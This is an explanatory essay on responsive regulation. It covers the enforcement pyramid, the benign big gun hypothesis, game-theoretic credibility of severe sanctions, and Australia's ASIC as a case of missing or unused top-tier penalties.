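# The missing top of the enforcement pyramid and the benign big gun problem

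## The enforcement pyramid and why its top matters

Responsive regulation is a theory of how public agencies can best get businesses to obey the law. A regulator who follows it starts with persuasion, moves to penalties only when a firm does not cooperate, and eases off once the firm complies. The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite developed the idea in the 1980s, drawing on fieldwork in coal mining, the drug industry and nursing homes. He and the American legal scholar Ian Ayres named the theory in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Colin Scott recounts in *The regulatory state and beyond* that Britain wrote responsive principles of enforcement into its Regulatory Enforcement and Sanctions Act of 2008.

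In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* (1990), Braithwaite argued that two opposing views of regulation were each half right. Most regulators believed that firms respond to reasoned persuasion, while most scholars of regulation believed that firms obey only when disobeying would leave them worse off. Braithwaite argued that executives have both a profit-maximising self and a law-abiding self, and that which one prevails depends on the moment and the context. A regulator who only ever persuades will eventually face executives who put profit first and exploit the leniency. A regulator who mostly punishes will alienate people who thought they were behaving responsibly.

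Punishment has other drawbacks. A mining inspectorate that prosecutes whenever it can spends more time in court than in mines. Heavy punishment also encourages firms to resist by hunting for loopholes. The state then writes narrower rules to close them, and inspectors end up checking for small, visible breaches instead of examining the underlying problems. Where technology changes faster than the state can rewrite the rules, the regulator has to rely on firms' willingness to follow the spirit of the law.

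All of this favours trying persuasion first and keeping punishment in reserve. Ayres and Braithwaite cite an estimate by Chester Bowles, based on his experience at the US Office of Price Administration during the Second World War. Bowles estimated that 20 percent of firms would comply with any rule unconditionally and 5 percent would try to evade it. The other 75 percent would probably comply, but only if the threat of punishment against the dishonest 5 percent was credible. These figures are one administrator's impression and shouldn't be treated as exact. But if they are even roughly right, most of the cooperation regulators get depends on sanctions that most firms will never experience.

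### Up the pyramid, rung by rung

The enforcement pyramid is a ranked set of responses, with the width of each layer showing its share of enforcement activity. Ayres and Braithwaite's example has six layers. Suppose an inspector finds that a nursing home ties residents to their chairs to save on staff.

The inspector starts at the base of the pyramid, with persuasion. She explains what the law requires and why the practice harms the residents, and she asks the manager to agree to a plan for ending it. Scott points out that statutes often do not mention this kind of response; regulators have the discretion to build the lower part of the pyramid themselves. If the home carries on, the agency sends a warning letter to put the breach on record and tell the owner that a penalty may follow. The next step is a civil penalty, a sum of money that the owner must pay without any criminal conviction.

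If the home still refuses, the agency prosecutes. A criminal penalty may cost no more than a civil one, but it brings a conviction and disgrace. The fifth response is to suspend the licence, or in other industries to shut down the plant for a time, which stops the firm's income. The last is to revoke the licence permanently, which ends the business. The owner can come back down the pyramid at any point by complying, and the regulator is supposed to forgive.

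Braithwaite cared about the form of the pyramid more than about these particular contents. The example suits workplace safety, pollution or nursing homes, and Ayres and Braithwaite say it would not fit banking. Under Ireland's Consumer Protection Act of 2007, in Scott's account, the regulator's responses run through compliance notices, written undertakings, prohibition orders and fixed payments, and stop at prosecution. There is also a second pyramid, which the state aims at a whole industry. It begins with self-regulation and moves to "enforced self-regulation", in which firms write their own rules and the state ratifies them and steps in when the firms fail to enforce them. Above that come detailed government rules with discretionary punishment, and finally the same kind of rules with automatic punishment. (Braithwaite later added further pyramids, John Braithwaite's website explains, including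 one for poor countries whose governments struggle against powerful corporations.)

The upper layers of the pyramid serve to deter and to incapacitate. Deterrence gets the owner to comply by making refusal look worse. Incapacitation removes the firm's ability to do further harm, whatever its owner wants or expects. Ayres and Braithwaite thought the pyramid needed both because some offenders do not respond to penalties. Regulators had told Braithwaite about nursing-home proprietors who so resented government instructions that they let the state close them down rather than obey. Fining such a proprietor achieves little, but taking away the licence or moving the residents elsewhere still protects the residents. Penalties also achieve little against incompetent firms. Scott, using a classification by the regulation scholars Robert Kagan and John Scholz, matches persuasion to firms that want to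 comply, credible threats to firms that weigh whether to comply, and removal from the market to firms that cannot comply even if they wish to.

A threat can deter firms for decades without being carried out, as long as they believe it, but incapacitation protects nobody until the regulator acts. A licensing power that no official would use might still deter firms that do not know this, but it cannot stop a dangerous firm from operating.

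### The benign big guns

The idea that severe powers and gentle manners belong together came out of a survey of how Australia's main business regulators enforced the law, reported in *Of Manners Gentle* (Grabosky and Braithwaite 1986). The two researchers approached 101 agencies and interviewed senior officers at 96 of them, mostly during 1984. The interviews usually lasted two or three hours, and both researchers were always present. They then scored each agency on 39 features of its policy and practice, such as the number of convictions it had won, its average fines, and whether its inspectors gave notice of their visits. A computer program paired the agencies with the most similar scores, then kept merging groups until a few large clusters remained.

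Grabosky and Braithwaite found seven types of agency and called one of them, a cluster of seventeen agencies, the "benign big guns". Its core members could do enormous damage to a company but never, or hardly ever, did so. Oil and gas regulators could stop production on a rig. Drug regulators could keep a product off the market after its maker had spent a fortune developing it. These agencies hardly ever used ordinary criminal prosecution either.

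The Reserve Bank of Australia, the country's central bank, was the purest case. It also supervised most of the commercial banks, and it could take control of one or recommend that the government suspend its licence. No bank had ever lost its licence, even temporarily, and the Reserve Bank's officials had never contemplated a criminal case. When interviewers asked what would happen if a bank deliberately defied it, an official answered that this was "inconceivable". Banks did as the Reserve Bank asked even where no legislation backed the request, such as when it asked them to lend less for speculative property. In 1979, the Bank of Adelaide began to fail after a subsidiary made bad real estate investments. The Reserve Bank's governor quietly told its chairman that he had two days to arrange a merger, or the Reserve Bank would seize control, and the merger went through. This is a very clear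 example of a severe sanction working without being used, although a failing bank is in a poor position to test whether a threat is real.

The Australian Broadcasting Tribunal, which licensed commercial radio and television stations, is a less encouraging example. A lawyer for a consumer group described its approach as "regulation by raised eyebrows". Between its creation in 1977 and the time of the study, the tribunal had not revoked or suspended a single licence for breach of its programme standards, and neither it nor the responsible minister had prosecuted a station. At most, it had renewed a few licences for a shorter period than usual or attached special conditions to them. In 1983, after complaints, it monitored nineteen radio stations and found that eight were playing less Australian music than the required 20 percent. It warned the worst offender, which was still in breach when the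 tribunal checked again a month later.

The cluster proves less than its name suggests. One of the 39 features that the researchers fed into the program was whether an agency had enormous powers over companies' finances which it threatened to use but never did, so the pairing of great power with great restraint was partly an input to the analysis. The researchers also conceded that the presence of a few agencies in the cluster, among them the patents office and a food inspectorate, made little theoretical sense.

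The same book contains a rival explanation. Grabosky and Braithwaite found that sixteen of the agencies dealt mainly with unusually large companies. Between 1981 and 1984 the median agency in that set won 0.2 convictions per 100 staff, against 33 for the rest. The sixteen include all eight agencies that they single out to illustrate the big guns' powers, among them the Reserve Bank and the tribunal. These regulators may have been gentle because their powers made harshness unnecessary, or because the firms they regulated were formidable. Grabosky and Braithwaite also considered whether regulators who deal with the same few firms year after year get results through the relationship and do not want to spoil it by suing. They suspected that both the relationship and the power of big business played a part, but said that their data could not separate the two.

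The survey also could not show whether the big guns got better results than other agencies, because it recorded how regulators enforced the law, not how well firms obeyed it. Braithwaite said so when he returned to the cluster in 1990, and he treated the cluster as a basis for "theoretical speculation". The theory of the benign big gun is thus a hypothesis that the survey prompted but did not test.

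### Three propositions about height

Braithwaite's hypothesis was that a regulator will secure the most cooperation, and the most compliance, under three conditions:

- it plays tit-for-tat with firms;
- it has a whole range of sanctions and of regulatory styles to move through;
- the most severe sanction in the range is very severe.

Tit-for-tat comes from game theory. Scholz had modelled regulation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players both do better if they cooperate than if they fight, but each is tempted to cheat while the other cooperates. The firm can comply or evade, and the regulator can be helpful or punitive. A regulator who plays tit-for-tat is helpful until the firm evades, turns punitive at once, and becomes helpful again as soon as the firm complies. A persistent evader can exploit such a regulator only once, while a firm that reforms regains the benefits of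 cooperation. The strategy works only if the firm and the regulator deal with each other repeatedly. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that trying persuasion first fails with a one-off fraudster.

The range of sanctions lets the regulator respond proportionately to each refusal to comply. Braithwaite pointed out that an agency with only one drastic power may find it politically impossible to use in any ordinary case.

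The third condition is the distinctive one. Braithwaite predicted that an agency with harsher penalties would punish less, although common sense suggests it would punish more harshly. Ayres and Braithwaite illustrate the prediction with a row of pyramids of equal area, where the area represents all of an agency's enforcement. The taller the pyramid, the thinner its top and the fatter its base, so a smaller share of cases ends in severe sanctions and a larger share ends in conversation. They compare this to nuclear deterrence between the superpowers, where the size of the weapons discouraged their use.

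Suppose compliance would cost a firm $2 million and the regulator's most severe penalty is a $500,000 fine. A firm that cares only about money will ignore the inspector and the letter, then pay the fine. Now suppose the regulator can also revoke a licence worth $50 million. If the firm thinks there is a 10 percent chance that refusal will end in revocation, refusal carries an expected loss of $5 million on top of the fine, so the firm does better to settle with the inspector at the first meeting. The threat at the top of the pyramid secures compliance without the regulator coming close to using it. If the firm puts the chance at 1 percent, the expected loss from revocation falls to $500,000, and refusing is again cheaper than complying, even with the fine added.

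Taking away the harshest sanctions therefore need not make regulation gentler. Braithwaite warned that if we "lop the tops off the enforcement pyramids", there will be less room for persuasion and self-regulation. An agency whose last resort is a modest fine has to impose it repeatedly or tolerate the breaches. Trade associations likewise lose a reason to keep their members in line when nobody believes that failure will bring stricter laws. Years later, *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* still presented this as "the paradox of the pyramid", in which the tough peak drives more of the useful work down to the base.

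Critics who argue that the top of the pyramid is missing accept much of this reasoning but use it against the theory. Some regulators have no legal power to impose severe sanctions, and others have the power but cannot realistically use it against a firm that is very large, politically powerful or hard to replace. Once the firm knows this, the regulator can back its persuasion only with the most severe sanction it would actually use, which may be much milder than the most severe one in the statute.

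## What makes a severe sanction credible

A sanction is credible when a firm believes that the regulator can and would impose it. Ordinarily, the regulator does have both the power and the will to do so. It has the power if a statute provides for the sanction and the courts would uphold it. It has the will if officials would impose the sanction on a firm that remained defiant after they had proof of its breach, and would accept the consequences.

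Deterrence depends directly on whether a firm believes the regulator can and will revoke its licence. A firm that wrongly thinks its licence is at risk will behave as carefully as one whose licence really is at risk. If it wrongly thinks the licence is safe, it will carry on until the regulator proves it wrong. The regulator's power and will matter to deterrence mainly because firms usually base their belief on them.

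Very severe sanctions often lack credibility because the regulator may be unwilling to use them. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1956) distinguished two kinds of threat. Someone who threatens to fight if attacked is announcing what he would want to do anyway. Someone who threatens to ram a car that won't give way is announcing an act that would hurt him too, and once the threat has failed he has no reason to carry it out. Fining a solvent company is usually a threat of the first kind, while revoking the licence of a city's only water supplier is closer to the second. Because a successful threat doesn't have to be carried out, Schelling thought a threat was too large only if its size made it hard to believe, as with atomic destruction for small misdemeanours.

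### The argument, premise by premise

The critique of responsive regulation applies this point to the enforcement pyramid:

1. A firm cooperates with persuasion because it expects harsher treatment if it refuses.
2. It expects only those sanctions that the regulator would actually use.
3. Against some firms, the regulator would not use the sanctions at the top of the pyramid.
4. So those firms need not cooperate when a breach is worth more to them than the penalties they really expect.

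Langbein and Kerwin showed that a rational firm often does better to hold out and negotiate than to comply at once, because delay postpones the cost of complying and the regulator may offer concessions. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that under a pyramid, holding out brings heavier penalties and more frequent inspections, which cancel the gains from delay. Their reply works only if the firm expects the escalation to continue past the point it can comfortably afford.

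Not every firm reasons like this. Ayres and Braithwaite report that profit-making nursing homes often agree to costly improvements even where inspectors never prosecute. The managers say they do so because it is the law or because the inspector is right about the residents. The premise therefore holds only for firms that calculate, or only when they do.

The claim that firms expect only usable sanctions assumes that they know which ones are usable. Ayres and Braithwaite accept the claim for sophisticated firms, which they say are unlikely to take much notice of a maximum penalty beyond the agency's "political capacity to deliver". But they also point out that a firm facing a range of sanctions has to estimate how severe and how likely each one is, which is expensive even for a large company with the best legal advice. The firm's uncertainty gives the regulator some room to bluff.

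Whether there are firms against which regulators cannot use the top of the pyramid is a question of fact, and the answer will differ between industries and countries. Even if such firms exist, they may still cooperate out of conscience or to protect their reputations.

If the argument's premises hold, the legal maximum is the wrong measure of a regulator's strength. A better measure is the highest usable sanction, the most severe sanction the regulator would actually impose on a given firm. It can differ between firms under the same statute and change over time for the same firm. For example, it might rise after a fatal accident or fall during a recession.

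### The warning in the original theory

Ayres and Braithwaite observe that many agencies have only one effective power, to suspend or withdraw a licence. They argue that relying on a single sanction is especially weak when the sanction is "cataclysmic", such as putting a television station off the air. Because an agency cannot politically or morally take such a drastic step except for the most extraordinary offences, its implied demand to "cooperate or else" has little credibility, and a very strict law can lead to too little regulation.

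The example fits poorly with the rest of their chapter. A few pages later, they list the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal's power to revoke licences among the enormous powers of the benign big guns. They therefore describe the same power first as a threat that nobody believes and then as the big stick that makes speaking softly effective. Both could be true of different stations or different offences. Ayres and Braithwaite say that the core big guns never, or hardly ever, used these powers, which fits either description.

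They compare an agency with one drastic power to a country that has nuclear weapons but no conventional forces. If a neighbour seizes a border village, the country must either start a nuclear war or let the village go, and the neighbour can guess which it will choose. They find the same pattern in criminal justice. Juries will not convict for rape when the sentence is death and they think this excessive, and many police officers decline to arrest drunk drivers when the law makes prison mandatory.

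A diagram by Ayres and Braithwaite shows five offences of increasing seriousness, A to E, and a law that provides only two penalties, which the public thinks suit offences C and D. Both penalties are too harsh for A and B, so the regulator has no politically acceptable way to punish those offences. They are also too lenient for E, which a bold enough firm may find profitable even after the heavier penalty. Ayres and Braithwaite propose adding at least three more sanctions, so that the regulator has an acceptable response to A, B and E and can match each escalation by the firm with one of its own.

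This remedy fills gaps between the rungs. It suits Ayres and Braithwaite's examples, in which the sanction is too drastic for the offence but the regulator could always use it for some graver one. They still expect a firm that keeps flouting the law to meet "patient but inexorable escalation" that eventually crushes it. The critics, however, claim that for certain firms the sanction is too drastic whatever the offence, because losing the firm would do just as much damage if its conduct were worse. Extra rungs lower down help against such a firm only if one of them is both usable and severe enough to outweigh what the firm gains from the breach.

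### The sums for a large firm and a small one

Suppose a breach earns a large firm $100 million, which it keeps whether or not the regulator finds out. The regulator detects such breaches half the time. When it detects one, it can fine the firm $50 million or revoke its licence, which would cost the firm $5 billion.

If detection always led to revocation, the expected penalty would be half of $5,000 million, or $2,500 million, which is twenty-five times the gain. But once the regulator has caught the firm, revocation would cost the public $2,000 million in lost services and disruption, and bring $200 million in benefits by preventing further harm. Leaving aside any effect on other firms, the public would be $1,800 million worse off, so the regulator settles for the fine.

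The firm can make the same calculation in advance. It expects to pay half of $50 million, or $25 million, for a breach that earns $100 million, so it goes ahead. Because the fine is the highest usable sanction, the $5,000 million penalty in the statute does not affect the firm's decision.

A usable sanction that cost the firm more than $200 million would deter it, since half of that exceeds the $100 million gain. That is only 4 percent of what revocation would cost the firm, but in this example the law provides nothing between the fine and revocation. Better inspection would not solve the problem, because even if the regulator caught every breach, the firm would pay $50 million and keep $100 million. Making revocation more painful would not help either, as long as the regulator remained unwilling to use it.

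So far the firm has been certain that the regulator will back down. Now suppose it thinks there is some probability *q* that detection will lead to revocation instead of the fine. Its expected penalty, in millions of dollars, becomes

0.5 × [(1 − *q*) × 50 + *q* × 5,000].

This exceeds 100 when *q* is greater than 150/4,950, or about 3 percent. A firm that is 96 percent sure the regulator would back down will therefore comply.

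Schelling (1980) worked out the general rule in *The Strategy of Conflict*. Suppose that, for the party under threat, compliance is worth 0, unpunished defiance is worth 1, and punished defiance is worth −*X*. The threat deters when the probability of punishment is greater than 1/(1 + *X*). In the example, the breach gains the firm $75 million on average if the regulator only ever fines, and loses it $2,400 million if the regulator always revokes. *X* is therefore 32, and the threshold is 1/33, again about 3 percent.

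The low threshold is a serious reply to the critique, because a regulator only has to convince a firm that there is a small chance of revocation. But the deterrent is fragile. If the firm's estimate of that chance falls from 4 percent to 2 percent, breaching becomes profitable again, and a firm with billions at stake has strong reason to pay lawyers and lobbyists to find out what the regulator would do.

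Schelling also explained that someone making a threat might prefer a small probability of carrying it out to a certainty because threats sometimes fail. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the firm will breach regardless of the threat, perhaps because head office doesn't know what a subsidiary is doing. A regulator bound to revoke after every detection must then expect a net public loss of $90 million (10 percent × one half × $1,800 million). If it were bound to revoke in only 4 percent of detected cases, the expected loss would be $3.6 million, and the threat would still deter a firm that weighs its expected losses.

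No agency could defend drawing lots to decide whether to close a company. But this much doubt can arise without a lottery, because a new minister or a fatal accident may make closure possible next year even if it is impossible now. *Modeling Environmental Discretion through Randomized Stratagies*, a paper from SOAS University of London, similarly argues that environmental agencies may get more compliance by being partly unpredictable.

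The outcome is different for a firm a hundredth of the size in a trade with many competitors. A breach earns it $1 million, the fine costs it $0.5 million, and revocation would cost it $50 million. Its customers could move to rivals within weeks, so revocation would cost the public only $1 million and bring $2 million in benefits. The regulator would therefore revoke. The firm's expected penalty is half of $50 million, or $25 million, against a gain of $1 million, so it complies when the inspector first asks.

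The small firm is exposed to revocation because others can replace it. Size alone does not explain the difference. If every figure had shrunk a hundredfold, revocation would have cost the public $20 million for $2 million in benefits, and the regulator would have backed down here too. A small firm that nobody can replace, such as the only clinic in a remote district, may therefore be safe from revocation.

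The example covers a single breach, but a regulator has more options when it deals with the same firms repeatedly. Cason and Ganghadaran (2006) describe a model by Harrington in which the agency divides firms into two groups by past performance and treats one group more severely. A firm may then comply even when compliance costs more in a given period than the expected penalty, which is useful where law or politics caps fines. But the regulator must be willing and able to carry out the harsher treatment, so the highest usable sanction still limits what this method can achieve.

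### Bluff and the image of invincibility

Regulators with weak penalties can still try to look strong. In *Environment and enforcement* (1984), Keith Hawkins reported a 30-month field study of the officers who controlled water pollution in Britain. The law looked severe because it made polluters liable regardless of fault and provided criminal penalties. In practice, the officers bargained with polluters and prosecuted only as a last resort.

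Ayres and Braithwaite, discussing the study, note that the fines following a prosecution were derisory. The officers therefore emphasised the humiliation of appearing in court and the bad publicity, and they presented enforcement as a process that would continue to an unpleasant end unless the polluter complied. In *Compliance Without Coercion*, a review of Hawkins's book, the American sociologist Albert Reiss (1985) stresses that the officers knowingly misrepresented how likely and how severe the penalties were. They wanted compliance, but they either did not control the penalty or found it too light to change anyone's behaviour. Enforcement was also slow and cumbersome. Reiss adds that polluters who knew the true odds might well have chosen to break the law.

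The study shows that firms can believe a regulator is formidable even when it lacks the power and will to impose severe sanctions. It also complicates the theory of the benign big gun, because it suggests that a regulator may obtain cooperation without one. Ayres and Braithwaite conclude that what may matter is whether firms perceive a regulator as both cooperative and formidable, even if it is neither. They call the impression that resistance is futile an "image of invincibility" and leave open how far bluff alone can sustain it. They doubt that such a fragile image would last long in a more litigious country such as the United States.

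Ayres and Braithwaite cite evidence that corporate safety departments exaggerate the regulator's power in order to win more authority for themselves. Sanctions can also deter people who never estimate the risk. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of a taxpayer called Smith, who thinks of a way to cheat, immediately thinks of trouble with the tax office, and drops the idea without asking how likely the trouble is. This kind of deterrence seems less dependable against a corporation that employs people to estimate such risks, though how firms perceive sanctions is an empirical question.

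A single famous case can strengthen or destroy an agency's image of power. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that an agency that has severe legal powers but rarely has the political support to use them may gain "enormous mileage" from one occasion when it does have that support and forces a powerful corporation to submit. Other firms will hear about it through trade gossip. The danger is that the first time the agency tries to use its most severe power, it will lose in court or ministers will force it to back down. Until then, firms could only guess whether the power was real. Ayres and Braithwaite compare such a defeat to what Vietnam and Afghanistan did to the image of the superpowers. An official's remark can also damage an agency's image. In 1987, the chairman of the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal said publicly that defects in the legislation had made it "a toothless tiger", and newspapers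 used the phrase in their headlines. The tribunal still had considerable powers in other matters, but Ayres and Braithwaite wonder whether broadcasters continued to believe in them.

Reiss had a different objection to bluffing. If lawmakers tell officials to secure compliance without giving them adequate means, the officials will be tempted to misuse the authority they have. He proposed giving officials means that suit the task and holding them accountable for how they use those means. It is also hard for a regulator to rely on misleading firms about the law when firms can get good legal advice.

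### Building a reputation for toughness

A regulator that does not want to bluff can try to give itself a reason to carry out the threat. Schelling's 1956 essay describes several ways of doing this. One is to give the decision to an agent who is rewarded for carrying out the threat and does not bear the resulting losses. Another is to make the punishment a legal obligation. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a law of this kind that leaves officials no discretion over punishment, which they liken to an army burning the bridges behind it. But Schelling noticed that when someone binds himself by a contract with a third party, his opponent can ask the third party to cancel it. By the same logic, a firm facing automatic revocation would lobby the legislature instead of arguing with the regulator.

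A regulator can also make its threats easier to believe by making punishment cheaper to impose. Ayres and Braithwaite borrow an idea from cartel theory, in which an offender that cooperates in its own punishment gets through the painful part sooner. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the stock markets, persuaded the broker E. F. Hutton and the oil company Gulf to pay for independent lawyers who reported publicly on their misconduct. The regulator still needs a severe sanction, because a firm will help to punish itself only if it expects something worse for refusing.

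Reputation is the most important method here. In Schelling's example, a car insurance company can threaten to sue over an accident more convincingly than a private driver can, because it will have many more accidents to settle and must avoid looking soft. A regulator might likewise revoke one licence, despite the great harm this would do, to frighten everyone else. Reinhard Selten's *The Chain Store Paradox* (1974) showed that this reasoning is harder to justify than it looks.

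A chain store has branches in twenty towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a shop, and the chain then either tolerates the rival or starts a price war that hurts them both. In the twentieth town the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it will tolerate the rival there. Since everyone knows this, fighting in the nineteenth town cannot affect what happens in the twentieth, and the chain will not fight there either. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* carries this reasoning back to the first town and concludes that every rival enters unopposed. Selten was disturbed by the gap between this conclusion and plausible behaviour, in which the chain fights early rivals to scare off later ones. He thought that explaining real behaviour would require a theory of limited rationality.

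Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, restored the intuition with a small change, supposing that rivals are not quite sure what kind of chain they face. It is probably an ordinary one that loses money by fighting, but it might be one that likes to fight. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight early on, because each fight keeps rivals unsure which kind it is. Rivals foresee this and stay away. If a rival would gain as much from an unopposed entry as it would lose in a price war, believing there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain likes to fight is enough to keep rivals out as long as more than ten towns remain. Milgrom and Roberts, in a companion paper, likewise found that costly price wars can be rational because of their effect on later challengers.

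This result explains how a sanction that is irrational in any single case can still be credible, if we treat the regulator as the chain and a breach as the opening of a new shop. It also explains why backing down even once is so damaging. In the model, once the chain tolerates a rival, everyone concludes that it is weak, and all the later rivals enter. Real regulators are supposed to forgive firms that reform, but other firms may find it hard to tell whether the regulator has forgiven a firm or given in to it.

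Kreps and Wilson, crediting Milgrom, report that the chain's reputation can survive even if every rival privately knows it is weak, as long as the rivals are unsure whether the others know. A public admission of weakness may therefore do more harm than an open secret, which is one way to understand why the "toothless tiger" headlines were risky.

The model is less encouraging for a regulator with only a few large firms. In the example above, revoking the large firm's licence left the public $1,800 million worse off. If each breach it deterred elsewhere saved the public $300 million, the revocation would have to deter more than six breaches to be worthwhile. An agency with three licensees might not expect to deter that many, though one with hundreds might. Permanent revocation also removes the firm, whereas a price war leaves the rival in place. Kreps and Wilson find that a chain can build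 its reputation against one persistent rival just as well as against many, but a regulator that has removed a firm can recover the cost only by deterring others.

Large firms have reputations to protect as well. In Kreps and Wilson's second model, neither side knows how tough the other is, which leads to a game of chicken. Both sides keep fighting at a loss, each hoping the other will give in first, and whichever gives in reveals that it was weak. A company that contests every penalty in court may be playing this game, accepting legal bills larger than the fine so that the regulator will hesitate next time. An agency that starts such a contest and then settles for a small penalty may end up worse off than if it had kept its threat vague, because its other licensees will have seen it give in.

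## Limits set by law and by a firm's wealth

A regulator can build a reputation for toughness only if the law gives it something tough to do. Often the law gives it too little, and the top of the pyramid is then missing before anyone asks whether officials would dare to use it. This happens in four ways:

- the law provides no severe sanction for the breach;
- the law provides a penalty, but the maximum is trivial beside what the firm can gain;
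- a severe sanction exists, but a court or another agency decides whether to impose it;
- the regulator can revoke the firm's licence but can do nothing milder.

If the maximum penalty is trivial, a firm can budget for it as a cost, much as if there were no sanction at all. Where a court or prosecutor holds the power to impose a severe sanction, the firm may still face one, but only after a delay and a process that the regulator doesn't control. Ayres and Braithwaite compared the position of a regulator that can only revoke a licence to having nuclear weapons and no army.

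The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which enforces company law and licenses financial firms, has had some version of all four gaps. It is also a fair test of the theory, because Australian lawmakers designed some of its powers to fit the pyramid.

### The gaps in ASIC's powers

Until 1993, a company director who breached statutory duties could be prosecuted, but the law offered little between prosecution and the mildest responses. Welsh (2009), in *Civil Penalties and Responsive Regulation*, describes how Parliament filled this gap with civil penalties, which a court can impose on the balance of probabilities. Until 2000, however, starting a civil penalty case barred a later prosecution for the same conduct, so ASIC could not escalate from one to the other. Breaching the duty to act with care and diligence was not a criminal offence, so the civil penalty was the top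 of the pyramid for that duty.

The ASIC Enforcement Review Taskforce (2017), a government panel, reviewed the rest of ASIC's powers and found a gap in the power to incapacitate. ASIC could ban someone from providing financial services, but that person could still own a financial services business, hold a senior post in it and supervise the people who dealt with customers.

The maximum penalties were also low. A company that broke a civil penalty provision of the Corporations Act faced at most A$1 million, a figure unchanged since 2004, and an individual faced at most A$200,000, unchanged since 1993. Parliament had fixed both in dollars, so inflation reduced their real value every year. A company could face several such penalties for repeated breaches, but an earlier inquiry into the financial system had still concluded that the maximums were unlikely to deter large firms. Harkness (2017)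 quotes the taskforce's view that they might be "substantially lower than the potential profits from misconduct".

ASIC could impose few of the severe sanctions itself. It investigated crimes, but the Commonwealth Director of Public Prosecutions decided whether to bring serious charges. Only a court could grant an injunction or order a civil penalty, and court cases could be very slow. The case against the founders of Storm Financial, a financial planning company whose collapse left more than 3,000 clients destitute, took a decade, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *Financial misconduct*. ASIC could also accept an enforceable undertaking, a settlement in which a firm makes promises that a court can enforce, but only if the firm consented.

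The taskforce describes a case that shows the gap below revocation. ASIC heard that a financial adviser had taken a client's money and might raid other clients' accounts to cover the loss. It asked the firm that held the licence to check those accounts, and the firm agreed. If the firm had refused, ASIC would have had no clear legal basis for insisting. It could have tried to vary, suspend or cancel the licence, but each required proof of a breach and usually a hearing, while clients remained exposed. The taskforce therefore recommended a power to direct licensees, for example to stop taking new clients or to hire qualified compliance staff. Under this proposal, ASIC could in urgent cases order a firm to stop an activity for up to 21 days before holding a hearing. Some firms objected that ASIC already had injunctions and that delay was a proper consequence of fair procedure. In response,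 the taskforce kept the hearing and the right of appeal but reduced the evidence ASIC would need to begin.

### Directors and banks

A regulator that has the right sanctions may still not use them in order of severity. Welsh interviewed a senior ASIC enforcement officer and a senior federal prosecutor, and counted the court cases that ASIC began between July 2001 and June 2009 over three duties of directors that it could enforce through either civil or criminal proceedings. Responsive regulation implies that civil cases should outnumber prosecutions, but Welsh found 85 prosecutions and 3 civil penalty applications.

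The two officials explained that ASIC and the prosecutors sought a conviction if the evidence would support one, and considered a civil penalty only after ruling that out. Welsh thinks public pressure was partly responsible. When ASIC brought a civil case against a well-known director, Stephen Vizard, senators and newspapers accused it of being soft on white-collar crime.

So in this area of law, the top of the pyramid was in use and the middle was missing. Welsh's count covers only court cases, so it omits warnings and administrative bans, and she had no data on whether directors complied. ASIC prosecuted only 85 cases in eight years, fewer than eleven a year. AICD's *Enforcement of directors’ duties in Australia* reports research with a similar figure, about fourteen defendants a year found liable for breaching their duties, and quotes a researcher as saying that the penalties can look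 more severe on paper than they are in practice.

The defendants in Welsh's cases were also people, not companies. ASIC treated the largest banks very differently, as a 2018 public inquiry led by Kenneth Hayne, a former High Court judge, showed. His interim report, quoted in ifa's *ASIC the best deal maker in town*, counted 1,102 proceedings that ASIC began between January 2008 and May 2018, of which ten were against major banks. That count means little by itself, because only a few of the many firms are major banks, but Hayne also reported that ASIC almost always negotiated when it found misconduct at a bank. In a passage that The New Daily (2018) reproduces, he wrote that the criminal prosecutions had "all been directed at individuals" and that ASIC had seldom sought civil penalties.

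ASIC often used infringement notices, which let a firm pay a fixed sum and close the matter without admitting anything. Over ten years, the major banks paid less than A$1.3 million under these notices. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the largest bank's profit in a single year was about 7,000 times that amount.

ASIC alleged that the insurer AAI's advertising was misleading. AAI denied this throughout the investigation, then paid four infringement notices totalling A$43,200. The penalty was about 0.01 percent of the A$426 million in premiums it had collected that year from the policies in question. An executive told the Royal Commission into Misconduct in the Banking, Superannuation and Financial Services Industry that the company's general view was to pay and move on. In the commission's *Final Report* (2019), Hayne concluded that the notices had neither punished nor deterred.

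Hayne drew a similar lesson from the "fees for no service" scandal, in which firms charged customers for financial advice they never gave. ASIC announced its investigation in April 2015 and published a report in October 2016. It accepted undertakings from two of the major banks in April 2018, a few days before the inquiry first took evidence on the subject. Some firms may have kept charging the fees until the public hearings. Hayne said that when ASIC had a reasonable prospect of proving a breach, its first question should be "Why not litigate?"

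### Larger penalties and thinner budgets

To address the low maximums, the taskforce proposed that a company's maximum penalty be the greatest of three amounts: A$10.5 million, three times the benefit from the breach, or 10 percent of a year's turnover, up to A$210 million. The Australian Government (2018) agreed, outright or in principle, to all 50 of the taskforce's recommendations. The bill to raise penalties was still before the Senate when Hayne reported in February 2019. Parliament later raised the maximum civil penalties significantly (Murrays Legal, *ASIC’s civil penalty regime*).

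It is hard to show that the new powers changed how ASIC behaved. In its response to Hayne's report, ASIC (2019) said that it had already adopted the "why not litigate?" stance, so its policy changed before the law did. ASIC's published list of later actions includes several lawsuits from 2019. One was against National Australia Bank, for dealing with unlicensed people who introduced home-loan customers, which shows that ASIC was willing to sue a major bank. But the list gives no totals, so it doesn't show whether ASIC sued more often than before or won larger penalties. Even if there had been a clear rise, it would be uncertain how much was due to the new powers and how much to the embarrassment of the inquiry.

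A regulator also needs money and staff to use its legal powers. Comino (2015) noted that ASIC's special account for large cases stood at A$30 million in February 2014. ASIC had spent about that much on a single case, against the mining company Fortescue Metals and its founder Andrew Forrest. A regulator in that position can threaten any one large company with a lawsuit, but would struggle to threaten two at once.

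Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, complain that responsive regulation barely addresses the problem of limited resources. They give the example of sea fishing in Britain, where boats land their catch at many places along the coast and inspectors can check only a very small proportion of them. No one knows how many breaches go undetected. The pyramid guides regulators in handling a firm they have caught breaking the rules, but fisheries inspectors rarely catch one.

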